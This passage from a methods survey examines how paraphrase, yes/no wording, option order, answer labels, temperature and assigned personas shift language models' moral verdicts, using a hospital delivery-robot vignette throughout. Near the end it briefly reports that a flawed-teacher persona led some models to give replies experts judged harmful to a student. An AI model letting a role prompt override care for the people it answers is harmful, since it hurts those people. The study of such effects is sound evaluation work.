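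The eleven models that answered both sets averaged 53% on the 51 original scenes and 44% on the generated ones. Abrams and colleagues attribute the gap to the generated set's more varied scenes and harder distractors. Changes in meaning could also have contributed, and 51 scenes are too few for a precise figure.

The main experiment presented the generated scenes in three versions. The first contained only an English description. The second added a formal description in the programming language Prolog, which numbered the objects and listed their properties. The third also included the list of norms. Twelve models answered, ten of them at temperature 0. The paper gives no temperature for the other two, both from OpenAI. Here is the share of scenes in which each of five models chose the right object.

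| | English only | + formal description | + formal description and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3 2B | 27.5% | 46.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 54.0% | 38.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| Mean of all twelve | 45.0% | 43.6% | 70.5% |

(The means in the table are averages of the published results for each model. The paper's text gives the first two as 44.2% and 44.1%.)

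The formal description mostly repeats facts already in the English text, so it is close to a paraphrase. Mean accuracy barely changed, but six models improved and six got worse, and the average absolute change was 7.7 points. A single model's accuracy can also hide changed judgments, because those that go from right to wrong cancel out those that go from wrong to right. Llama-3 3B must have gone from right to wrong on at least 22% of the scenes.

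The largest changes came from small models, which Abrams and colleagues ran in a compressed form. GPT-4.1 changed by only 2.6 points. A robot that runs a small model on its own hardware may therefore be much more sensitive to format than one that queries a large model over a network. Hosted models aren't necessarily stable, though, since GPT-4o-mini changed by almost 9 points.

Adding the norms, unlike rewording the situation, gives the model new information. The model no longer has to work out which norm people would follow. It only has to apply one from a list, and a rule such as serving with clean kitchen items almost identifies the right mug. A robot builder who already knows the norms should put them in the prompt, but a researcher testing whether the model's own judgments match people's should leave them out, because GPT-4.1's 99.6% with the norms supplied is little evidence of what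 it would have chosen without them.

### Everyday moral conflicts

SNIC compares formats across thousands of scenes but doesn't report how many individual verdicts flipped. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted flips using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or asked for more information. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted a verdict as flipped if it differed from the most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

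| Change to the post | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Surface edit: a sentence removed, a trivial detail changed or an irrelevant one added | 7.5% |
| A persuasive sentence, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| The story retold in a neutral first or third person | 24.3% |

Verdicts also vary when the text doesn't change at all. In 8.3% of cases, the three runs on the original post were not unanimous, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface edits had little effect beyond this noise. But three runs have more opportunities to disagree than a single comparison has. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and the model gives the rarer one with probability $q$. Then

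$$P(\text{three runs not unanimous}) = 3q(1-q)$$

$$P(\text{new run differs from the majority of three}) = q(1-q)\,[1+4q(1-q)]$$

The second probability is always between one third and two thirds of the first, so 7.5% should be compared with a noise level of roughly 3% to 6%. This range is only approximate because the study has five possible verdicts. Surface edits probably have a small effect.

The 24.3% for retelling is too large to be noise, but the retold stories also came with a different evaluation prompt, so the study can't show how much of the 24.3% comes from the narration. The original prompt named the Reddit forum and used its labels, such as "You're the Asshole", while the new ones used the phrase "at fault". Prompt changes can flip many verdicts even without a retelling. In a separate test with 100 unaltered posts, moving the instructions into the system prompt flipped 22.5%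 of the verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8%.

A change of narrator may reasonably affect a judgment. People telling their own story may leave out what makes them look bad, and a reader can reasonably allow for that. A neutral retelling removes this reason for caution. It can also change the facts. In one published example, "my ex" becomes "their partner".

Robot builders can run into the same problem if they test a model on vignettes about "a delivery robot" but the deployed robot describes its situation as "I am carrying blood samples", because the point of view has changed. They should test the model with the wording that the robot will send.

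Verdicts that originally blamed no one flipped 54.0% of the time across the various changes, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. Verdicts were also about twice as likely to flip on posts where a model's answers varied a lot between identical runs as on posts where they hardly varied. Researchers can therefore run the original vignettes a few times to find which ones most need paraphrases. The flips were often serious, with 58% changing whether the narrator was to blame at all.

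### One case, nine questions

A researcher can also keep the situation the same and reword the question about it. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) did this in *Not ready for the bench* with 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a navigation device counts as a car "accessory". They used nine fixed templates instead of asking a model for paraphrases, so they knew exactly how the questions were related. For example, "Is John covered?" and "Is John not covered?" need opposite answers to express the same verdict. Other templates asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered two lettered options.

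Models gave the same verdict on all nine questions in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and case. This low count partly reflects the choice of models, since the fifteen include GPT-2 and several that had no training in following instructions. When asked the plain yes/no question, six models gave the same answer for at least 92% of the cases. A model that says "yes" to everything contradicts itself when the question is negated with "not", regardless of how it judges the case.

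GPT-4 did better, giving the same verdict on at least eight of the nine questions in 68 of the 138 cases, or about half. Some of the remaining inconsistency may come from questions that people would also find confusing, like whether they disagree that John is not covered. The human participants answered only one version of each question, so there is no way to check.

Agreement with people also depended on the question. For the larger Llama model trained to follow instructions, the plain yes/no question explained 52% of the variance in human answers, while another produced a negative relationship. A researcher who tried several questions and chose which result to publish could report almost any level of agreement for this model. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping" by people who want a particular outcome. For robot vignettes, the best approach is to use the same plainly worded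 question, without negation, for every paraphrase.

### Facts that ought to change the verdict

A model that always gives the same answer passes every paraphrase test. Researchers therefore also need to change a relevant fact and check whether the verdict changes.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, made such versions of 302 dilemmas in which someone can either follow a moral rule or break it, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. They had GPT-4o spell out the benefit of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that "hostages" became "your family". For each version they combined three forms of the question, both orders of the options and ten runs, which makes 60 answers. If $x$ is the original and $v(x)$ the changed version, the effect is

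$$\text{shift} = P(\text{break the rule} \mid v(x)) - P(\text{break the rule} \mid x)$$

where both probabilities are averages over the question forms and orders. This keeps a quirk of one prompt form from passing for a response to the facts.

Nearly all of the 22 models moved towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. So did the 132 people who answered a subset of 20 dilemmas. People moved most when the victims were close to them (12.2 points) and least when the text spelled out the benefits (8.3 points), whereas the models on average responded most to the benefits. Agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not reliably predict agreement on the shifts. One small Mistral-based model matched people on only 35% of the originals, yet its shifts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with theirs when the text described the suffering vividly, although correlations based on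 20 dilemmas are rough.

Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that their experiment lacks a control with morally irrelevant changes. An extra sentence about the weather might also have moved the answers by a few points. A better design for the corridor robot would use the original, the acceptable paraphrase, and a version in which a surgeon is waiting for the blood results. If the paraphrase moves the verdict about as much as adding the surgeon does, the verdict isn't a reliable response to urgency.

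### Are people any more consistent?

Survey researchers have long known that wording also affects people's answers. One could object that a model trained on human text should reproduce this effect, and that it is unfair to expect models to be more consistent than the people they are compared with.

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open models the same reworded instructions for two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion it expresses. They compared the answers under nine rewordings with those under the original instructions, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions of answers are identical. For each text and wording, they collected 10 answers from people and 100 from each model.

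| | Average distance | Standard deviation across the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Models | 0.22 | 0.14 |

At first sight people look more sensitive than the models. But ten answers give a very rough distribution, and two groups of ten people would differ noticeably even if they had read the same instructions. The standard deviations are more informative. For people the distance was nearly the same whatever the rewording, which suggests that much of it is sampling noise, while the models hardly reacted to some rewordings and reacted strongly to others. (The noise could also conceal some real effects in people.)

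Wording did affect people somewhat. Li and colleagues found statistically significant changes in 8 of 18 comparisons, where chance would produce about one. Most of the eight involved new answer labels, added definitions or other changes that could alter how someone understands the task. A minor change of conjunction had no detectable effect on people and little effect on the models. The statistical test probably overstates the human effects, because it treats the answers as independent even though each person rated 20 texts.

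The objection is therefore partly right, but a model's flips still matter. A published human average normally comes from a single wording. If a paraphrase would have moved that average too, the agreement figure is less certain than it looks, and the remedy is to test paraphrases on people as well. A robot in the corridor also has to do one thing or the other, and its choice affects the nurse and the visitors even if the same word might have swayed a person.

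The experiment tested reworded instructions for classifying texts, so it is only indirect evidence about robot vignettes. A researcher who is already running a survey could get direct evidence with little extra work by giving a third of the participants the original vignette, another third one paraphrase, and the rest a second paraphrase. If the model's answers change across the versions but people's don't, the model is too sensitive to wording. If both change, the paraphrases may have altered a fact not listed in the table.

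## Option order, answer labels and yes/no questions

After describing the situation, researchers often instruct the model to "Answer yes or no". Suppose the model answers "no" to "Do you approve of the robot driving between the visitors?" The answer may reflect a negative judgment of the manoeuvre, but it may also reflect a bias towards the word "no" whatever the question, or towards whichever option the prompt prints last, which in "yes or no" is also "no".

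Asking the same question a hundred times can't distinguish the three explanations, because they all predict the same word every time. Response-form bias is the part of an answer that comes from the answer words, labels or order. A model's stance is how it leans on a case after the researcher averages out the effects of prompt form. To separate stance from response-form bias, the researcher has to change the form of the prompt while keeping the decision the same.

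### Flip pairs

A flip pair is two prompt forms that pose the same decision and differ in one factor. "Do you approve of the robot driving between the visitors?" and "Do you oppose the robot driving between the visitors?" make such a pair, since a model in favour should answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Let $p_+$ be the share of runs in favour when being in favour takes a "yes", and $p_-$ the share in favour when it takes a "no". Then

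$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here $z$ estimates the stance, from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour), and $b$ measures the bias. If $p_+ = 0.55$ and $p_- = 0.85$, then $z = 0.40$ and $b = -0.30$. The model is in favour in 70% of runs on average, but in 85% when "no" is the answer in favour and 55% when "yes" is.

A consistent model would answer "no" in half the runs of a flip pair, whatever its stance. The actual share is $(1-b)/2$, which is 65% in this example.

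So far, $b$ still mixes the word with its position. Printing "no or yes" in place of "yes or no" separates them:

$$\text{word} = \frac{b_{\text{yes first}} + b_{\text{no first}}}{2}, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{b_{\text{yes first}} - b_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

The usual contrast, $b_{\text{yes first}}$, is the sum of the word effect and the position effect. If it is −0.30, and the contrast with "no" first is −0.10, then the word effect is −0.20 (towards "no") and the position effect is −0.10 (towards the last option).

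### Huang's crossed design

Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, made these comparisons on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations that differ mainly in how much the model reasons before it answers. Across 1.35 million calls, Huang posed 20 moral dilemmas about subjects such as tyrannicide and assisted suicide, each setting a moral rule against the benefit of breaking it. Nineteen of the texts come word for word from an experiment by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, who had found a yes-no bias in models but not in people. None of the dilemmas is about a robot. The main results cover 18 of the 20, because some models refused to answer the other two.

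Changing the order of the options can't separate the word "no" from the negative verdict, because "no" always means that verdict. Huang therefore also used letters as answers, with A meaning yes and B meaning no in half of the forms and the reverse in the other half. Combining the two verbs (approve or oppose), the two letter meanings and the two printed orders gives eight forms. Across all eight, a model without response-form bias affirms in half of its answers, whatever its stance. Any excess is a verdict pull, a tendency to affirm whatever the question asks.

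These are the results for six models with reasoning switched off. Negative numbers in the first three columns mean a bias towards "no" or the last option.

| | Yes/no contrast | Word | Position | Verdict pull (letters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
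| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

A contrast of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" in about 95% of the calls that listed "yes" first. It usually denied both approving of an action and opposing it. The evidence suggests that the model favored the word "no" itself, rather than that it was neutral. A neutral model could also deny both, but it should do so when a letter stands for "no" as well, and Sonnet 4.5's verdict pull with letters was close to zero. When Huang let the model answer in its own words, it nearly always picked a side. The exact figures are uncertain because about a fifth of Sonnet 4.5's answers weren't a usable yes or no, and only 43% of the planned sets of four yes/no forms were complete.

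GPT-5.6 Luna appears almost unbiased on the yes/no contrast, but with letters as answer labels it affirmed in 71% of calls. Huang's figures imply that it approved of breaking the rule in 57% of calls where affirming meant approval, and opposed the same action in 85% of calls where affirming meant opposition. The bias toward affirming was about as large when numerals or plus and minus signs replaced the letters. The yes/no questions can't show whether Luna also has a bias toward the word "no" that cancels the bias toward affirming, or whether the bias toward affirming arises only when a code stands for the answer.

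The pull also depends on the verbs in the question. Huang reran the experiment on three configurations, replacing the approve/oppose questions with pairs in which each question asks about one of the two possible actions. For the corridor, such a pair might be "Should the robot drive between the visitors?" and "Should the robot wait?" Luna's verdict pull fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards the word "no" appeared. Luna's +0.42 may therefore not carry over to questions other than approve/oppose ones. Sonnet 4.5's lean towards "no" grew slightly, to −0.96.

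The July 2026 version of the paper reported a verdict pull near zero for every frontier model. It didn't include Luna or GPT-5.4 mini, whose pull is +0.22 without reasoning. In the current version, 20 of the 23 configurations have at least one response-form bias larger than 0.05 that remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Models can also favour a particular letter, so switching from yes/no to letters doesn't solve the problem. Without reasoning, Opus 5 had a preference of 0.32 between the letters A and B, but almost none (0.01) between the numerals 1 and 2.

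### Which verdicts flip

An average over 18 dilemmas says little about any one of them. To describe single cases, Huang fits a logistic model:

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The stance $\theta$ comes from ratings and runs from −1 to 1. The prompt form shifts the stance by $m$, and $s$ determines how abruptly verdicts change from one side to the other. A model with a small $s$ is decisive. Every call used temperature 1, but $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across configurations, so $s$ isn't just the sampling temperature.

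If $m = 0.4$ and $s = 0.3$, then for a contested norm with $\theta = 0.1$ the first form gives $\sigma(0.5/0.3) = 0.84$ and the second gives $\sigma(-0.3/0.3) = 0.27$.

| | $p_+$ | $p_-$ | $z$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested norm, $\theta = 0.1$ | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Settled norm, $\theta = 0.9$ | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

The most common verdict on the contested norm changes with the form, but the most common verdict on the settled norm only becomes a little less frequent. In this model, the majority flips whenever $\theta$ is closer to zero than $m$ is, because $\theta + m$ and $\theta - m$ then have opposite signs. The value of $s$ affects only the size of the majorities.

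Haiku 4.5 without reasoning comes close to this example, with $s = 0.38$ and $m = -0.42$ for the word. The minus sign means the pull is towards "no", so $p_-$ is the larger of the two. Seven of the 18 dilemmas had a stance between $-0.42$ and $0.42$.

To test the model, Huang fixed its predictions for Haiku on ten new dilemmas before looking at any of the yes/no answers. The average pulls were close to those predicted, at −0.49 for the word (predicted −0.44) and −0.32 for position (predicted −0.37). Predictions for single dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, though all ten dilemmas were fairly contested, which left less variation to predict. A researcher can use the model to estimate the average pull on contested norms, but not to predict which norms will have their answers flipped.

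Under the logistic model, a biased system can also pass a test for bias if few of the dilemmas are close to a tie. Gemini 3 Flash had a yes/no contrast of only −0.03, but just 3 of the 18 dilemmas were close enough to a tie for a bias to show. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had a contrast of +0.01 with 17 dilemmas near a tie, which is much better evidence that yes/no wording hardly affects it. Almost any model will look unbiased if a robot builder tests it only on clear-cut questions, such as whether a robot may push a visitor over.

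### Ratings and free text

A model can rate an option without answering "yes" or "no". For each dilemma, Huang asked for ratings of the action and of its alternative and took the difference. If a model gives driving between the visitors 3 out of 10 and waiting 8 out of 10, the stance is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. The subtraction also cancels any bias that raises both ratings by the same amount. This is useful because GPT-4 rated some robot behaviour well above the human averages in the reruns by Wachowiak and colleagues.

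The rating questions varied the scale (0–10 or 0–100), its direction, and the key word ("acceptable", "right" or "should"). With sampling noise removed, the stance on a typical dilemma varied across these forms by 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. The two forms of a yes/no flip pair correspond to stances of $z + b$ and $z - b$, so Sonnet 4.5's contrast of −0.91 is a spread of 0.91 on the same axis. Ratings were far steadier than yes/no answers for Sonnet 4.5, but not for models with small contrasts.

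The key word alone explained about 45% of the variation between rating forms, while the choice between a 0–10 and a 0–100 scale explained only 2–3%. Some of the key word's effect is probably legitimate, since "acceptable" and "should" mean different things, although Huang treats the forms as equivalent.

Small models can be much worse. The open-weight Qwen3.6-35B had a spread of 0.40 without reasoning. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B had a lower spread of about 0.20, but this is less impressive because it rated nearly every dilemma close to the midpoint.

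Huang also let models answer in their own words. He asked each model what it would do and told it not to reply with yes, no or a letter. Two language models from different families then sorted the replies by the course of action chosen. In 97.5% of 23,035 replies, both judged that the model had committed to one course. They sometimes disagreed about whether a reply committed at all, but never about which course it chose. Swapping the options in the judges' prompts didn't change any verdicts. Huang also checked 120 difficult replies by hand. On whether a reply committed, he agreed with one judge in 88% of cases and with the other in 78%.

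Free-text answers and ratings both correlated well with the balanced yes/no answers. Across dilemmas, the typical correlation was 0.87 both between free text and ratings and between free text and the yes/no stance $z$. Free text has a drawback for studying robot norms, because "What would you do?" leads the model to choose between two actions. A reply that the robot should wait doesn't show whether driving between the visitors is forbidden or merely second best. To find out, the researcher would have to ask whether the action is allowed, let the model answer in its own words again, and adapt the judges' categories.

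### What reasoning changed

Reasoning before the answer reduced the largest biases. The yes/no contrast went from −0.91 to −0.22 for Sonnet 4.5, from −0.74 to −0.42 for Haiku 4.5, and from −0.32 to −0.04 for Opus 5.

Reasoning didn't reduce every bias. With maximum reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 nearly lost its pull towards the last option (from −0.13 to −0.02) but kept its pull towards the word "no". Luna's verdict pull with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.22 at high effort, but its yes/no contrast stayed near −0.08, so measuring only the contrast would have missed the improvement. GPT-5.4 mini got worse. Its contrast was +0.01 without reasoning, +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort.

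Asking a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will. At the low-effort setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of calls and Sonnet 5 in 99.1%. Researchers who compare reasoning settings should record how many reasoning tokens the model used.

### "Case 1" or "(A)"

Huang's dilemmas have little to do with machines, but Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, used scenarios about self-driving cars, which are closer to a robot's situation. They started from an experiment by Takemoto, who had asked models what a car with failed brakes should do. Each prompt described two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the model had to choose the better one.

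The program that generated the scenarios didn't balance the order of the options. When the choice was between humans and pets, Case 1 spared the pets about three quarters of the time, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to value pets above people. Replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost all of Llama-2 7B's apparent moral preferences. With the new labels, the model nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer.

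Oh and Demberg then generated 50,000 balanced scenarios and counted how often a small change to the prompt altered the model's choice.

| Change to the prompt | Llama-2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" replace "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| The labels trade places, the outcomes stay | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| The outcomes trade places, the labels stay | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |

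Some of these changes are sampling noise, because the models ran at temperature 0.6. The paper doesn't report how often choices change when the same prompt is repeated, but adding separator bars to the prompt changed only 11% of Llama-3.1 70B's choices, so noise can't account for changes in more than about that share of the model's choices.

Mistral's results in the table suggest a preference for a printed position, although Oh and Demberg interpret them as a preference for a particular label. If Mistral preferred the label "Case 2", its choice of outcome should have changed in both of the lower rows, but it changed mainly when the outcomes moved. Llama-3.1 70B changed its choice more often when only the labels moved, perhaps because a list that begins with "Case 2" is unusual and confusing. A researcher who can balance only one thing should therefore move the options and leave the labels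 in their normal order.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and recent ones are probably steadier. But if the permissive option comes first in most items of a robot-norm survey, any model's preference for the first option will look like a permissive attitude towards robots.

### Why the directions differ

The Claude models Huang tested mostly leaned towards the last option in yes/no questions. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt Architecture Induces Methodological Artifacts in Large Language Models*, found that models preferred the first option when judging similarity. In Oh and Demberg's balanced scenarios, GPT-4 chose "Case 2" 59% of the time and "Case 1" 33%, and its other answers were invalid. In tests in English, German and Polish, models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement, whereas people answering surveys tend to agree.

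These results are compatible because the studies measured different combinations of effects. "Case 2" is both a label and a position, so a preference for it could come from either. A lean towards "no" can come from the word itself, the negative verdict or the last position, and a study that doesn't vary all three measures some combination of their effects. The models also differ. In Huang's data, Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards "no", while its successor, Sonnet 5, leaned slightly towards "yes".

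Even within a single model, the direction of the order bias can change with the answer labels. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the last option when the answers were "yes" and "no" (−0.13), towards neither with A and B (+0.01), and towards the first with plus and minus signs (+0.13). No standard correction will therefore work for every published yes/no result. The bias has to be measured on the model and answer format that the study used.

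### Balancing a robot-norm item

The corridor question can serve as an example. The procedure takes eight prompt forms.

1. Write the question and its exact opposite. For permission, these could be "Is the robot allowed to drive between the visitors?" and "Is the robot forbidden to drive between the visitors?" Don't pair "should" with "should not", since a model can consistently deny both when an action is optional. For a "should" question, keep the question fixed and vary only the labels and order.
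2. Let A mean yes in half the forms and B mean yes in the other half.
3. Print the "yes" option first in half the forms and second in the other half, so that every combination with the other two factors occurs once.
4. Run each form the same number of times, in separate calls. Keep refusals and unusable answers as a category of their own and report how often each form produced them.
5. Over all eight forms, count how often the model permitted the action, answered yes, chose A, and chose the first option.

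Suppose the model answers yes this often (the numbers are invented):

| Yes is | Printed | "Allowed?" | "Forbidden?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 45% | 25% |
| A | second | 75% | 55% |
| B | first | 55% | 35% |
| B | second | 85% | 65% |

The model permits the action in 60% of runs, by answering yes to "allowed" or no to "forbidden". It answers yes 55% of the time, chooses A 45% and chooses the first option 35%. Without response-form bias, all three of these figures would be 50%. Doubling a share and subtracting 1 puts it on Huang's scale, so the 60% becomes a stance of +0.20 and the 35% becomes a position pull of −0.30.

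The form in the top left cell, used alone, gives the result that the robot isn't allowed to drive between the visitors, by 55% to 45%, but the balanced answer is a weak "allowed". The stance is so close to zero that the item should be treated as contested, and a robot in this situation would do better to ask a person. Rating the action and its alternative provides a further check, because the answers are neither "yes" nor a letter.

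If the human survey used a single form, the researcher should also run that form and report its agreement figure next to the balanced one. Reversing the options for half of the human participants would show whether the order affected them too. A later study should recheck the measured effects before reusing them, since Huang saw one position effect roughly halve within seven weeks even though the model name stayed the same.

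## The role the model is told to play

After balancing the labels and their order, a researcher still has to decide what to put in the system prompt, which all eight forms of the corridor question can share. The prompt usually gives the model a persona, and changing the persona, like changing the verb, can turn the question into a different one.

### Five roles for one vignette

A researcher can assign a model any of at least five roles when asking it to judge the corridor vignette, in which a delivery robot would save a minute by driving between two visitors.

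| Role | System prompt | Question after the vignette | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (empty) | Should the robot drive between the visitors? | What the provider's assistant would say |
| Study participant | You are a participant in a research experiment. | Should the robot drive between the visitors? | What a typical respondent would answer |
| Expert | You are an ethicist who advises hospitals. | Should the robot drive between the visitors? | What a professional could defend |
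| Member of a group | You are a 70-year-old retired bus driver from Brazil. | Should the robot drive between the visitors? | What people like that tend to think |
| The robot | You are a delivery robot in a hospital. | Should you drive between the visitors? | What to do next |

These questions can have different right answers. Most respondents might see no harm in the shortcut, while an ethicist might object that a hospital shouldn't teach its robots to interrupt people. A model that played both roles well would then give different verdicts without being inconsistent.

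A model with an empty system prompt still has a role, because its provider has trained it to behave as a certain kind of assistant. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave four models 131 everyday disputes on which human judgments averaged out to neutral. The models rated who was to blame, from 1 (the person who posted the dispute) to 5 (the others), with no persona and with 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, politics and personality. GPT-4o averaged 2.86 without a persona, higher than its average for any group of personas. LLaMA-4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B gave lower ratings without a persona than with one, so the answer without a role is not a midpoint between the roles.

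### Variation across personas and within one

Suppose a model rates the shortcut from 0 to 5, three times as a nurse and three times as a visitor. If the nurse's ratings are 2, 2 and 2 and the visitor's are 4, 4 and 4, the persona explains all the variation. If the nurse's ratings are 2, 3 and 4 and the visitor's are 4, 2 and 3, both personas average 3, so the persona explains none of the variation. A researcher who collected only the first rating from each persona would see a 2 and a 4 in both cases.

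Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured the two kinds of variation separately using the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard instrument in moral psychology. Respondents rate, from 0 to 5, how relevant 15 considerations are to right and wrong and how much they agree with 15 moral statements. The 30 questions cover five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

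Fifteen models each answered as 100 personas. The personas came from a large collection of generated descriptions and included a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants and a Deaf teenager. Each model answered every question ten times per persona, at temperature 0.1 and with one question per call, for a total of 30,000 requests per model. The prompt asked for the rating first and then the reasoning.

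Let $\mu_{pq}$ be the mean rating that a model gives as persona $p$ on question $q$, and $\sigma_{pq}$ the standard deviation of its repeated ratings. Moral robustness $R$ is the inverse of the average standard deviation within a persona:

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma}, \qquad \bar\sigma = \frac{1}{|P||Q|}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\sigma_{pq}$$

Moral susceptibility $S$ is the standard deviation of the persona means, averaged over the questions:

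$$S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_q \tau_q, \qquad \tau_q = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_p(\mu_{pq}-\bar\mu_q)^2}$$

Here $\bar\mu_q$ is the average of the persona means on question $q$. These are the ranges for each family of models:

| Family | Models | Robustness $R$ | Susceptibility $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 92–108 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 2 | 10–28 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT | 5 | 10–14 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama | 2 | 4.4–4.6 | 0.67–0.71 |
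| DeepSeek | 2 | 3.3–4.1 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok | 2 | 3.3 | 0.77–0.92 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest robustness, 108, which means an average standard deviation of about 0.009. If nine of ten ratings are identical and the tenth differs by one point, the standard deviation is 0.32. Sonnet's average would therefore result if about 97% of the combinations of persona and question got ten identical ratings and the rest each had one stray rating. DeepSeek V3's robustness of 3.3 would fit one stray rating in nearly every combination.

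Susceptibility varied much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest value, 1.04, and GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, 0.66 and 0.67. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave by far the most replies without a readable rating. Across the models, $R$ and $S$ were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so a model that gives the same verdict in every run may still give a different one when the system prompt changes.

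Some personas changed the ratings a lot. Averaged over the models, questions about authority scored 2.55 without a persona, 4.58 with the persona of a traditionalist who believes that Christmas belongs only in December, and 1.64 with that of a sceptical statistician. In most models, personas changed ratings more for loyalty, authority and purity than for care and fairness, perhaps partly because care and fairness ratings were already near the top of the scale. If the pattern carries over to robots, a persona should affect judgments about whether a robot must obey a supervisor more than judgments about whether it may hurt someone.

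Costa and colleagues conclude that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, largely determines robustness, and that the earlier training on large amounts of text determines susceptibility. Model family explains 96% of the variance in the logarithm of $R$, but models from one family also share training data and a provider's servers, so the family effect may not come from post-training. The claim about susceptibility has weaker support. Family explains 54% of its variance, which isn't statistically significant with 15 models but is hardly evidence that family doesn't matter.

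### What temperature does to the two measures

For five OpenAI models, Costa and colleagues calculated robustness and susceptibility at different temperatures from the probabilities of the six possible ratings. As the temperature rose, robustness fell rapidly and susceptibility changed more moderately. The models stayed in the same order throughout the range tested. For the smallest models, the team also drew 50 samples per question at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and the results agreed well with the calculated values.

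An example shows why the measures behave differently. If the nurse persona gives a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4 at temperature 1, the mean is 3.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. At temperature 0.1, the probability of a 3 rises to 0.98, so the mean falls to 3.02 and the standard deviation to 0.13. Every persona's ratings vary less in this way as the temperature approaches 0, and $R$ rises without limit.

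The gaps between personas can grow or shrink. If the visitor persona has the opposite probabilities, its mean rises from 3.6 to 3.98, and its gap with the nurse persona grows from 0.2 to 0.97. If the visitor instead gives a 3 with probability 0.7, the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.02. Over many personas and questions, these changes partly cancel out.

Robustness figures can be compared only if they were measured at the same temperature. At a low temperature, a slight difference between two roles can look like a firm disagreement, because the model may always answer 3 in one role and always answer 4 in the other.

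### Professional roles

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, told 14 models to play a teacher and compared their answers to two personality questionnaires with the averages of 100 working teachers. The models answered like idealised teachers, scoring lower on emotionality and higher on honesty and humility than the real ones. Other expert personas may also produce the textbook version of a profession. If so, telling a model to play a nurse would work better for asking what nursing standards require of a hospital robot than for predicting what nurses would say.

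The models also answered 88 open-ended dilemmas from school life. Nine experts sorted the answers into three levels of moral reasoning, from self-interest (1) through social rules (2) to general principles (3). DeepSeek-V3 averaged 2.00 in English and 2.93 in Chinese, so the language of the prompt can greatly affect how a model plays a role. These scores need some caution, because one Qwen3 configuration has exactly the same five category scores in both languages, which looks like a copying error. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had little effect on the personality scores or the level of reasoning.

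In a third experiment, the prompt gave the teacher a flaw, such as laziness or offensiveness, and the model then replied to a student. The experts judged 92% of DeepSeek-R1's replies harmful, but only 13% of Baichuan2-7B's. A few words about a character's personality can evidently override the standards of the character's profession, so introducing the corridor robot with "You are a delivery robot that hates delays" could bias the model's judgments.

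Every condition in the main experiments gave the model a role, so the results show how models behave as teachers but not how much the word "teacher" changed their behavior.

### Judging someone and being someone

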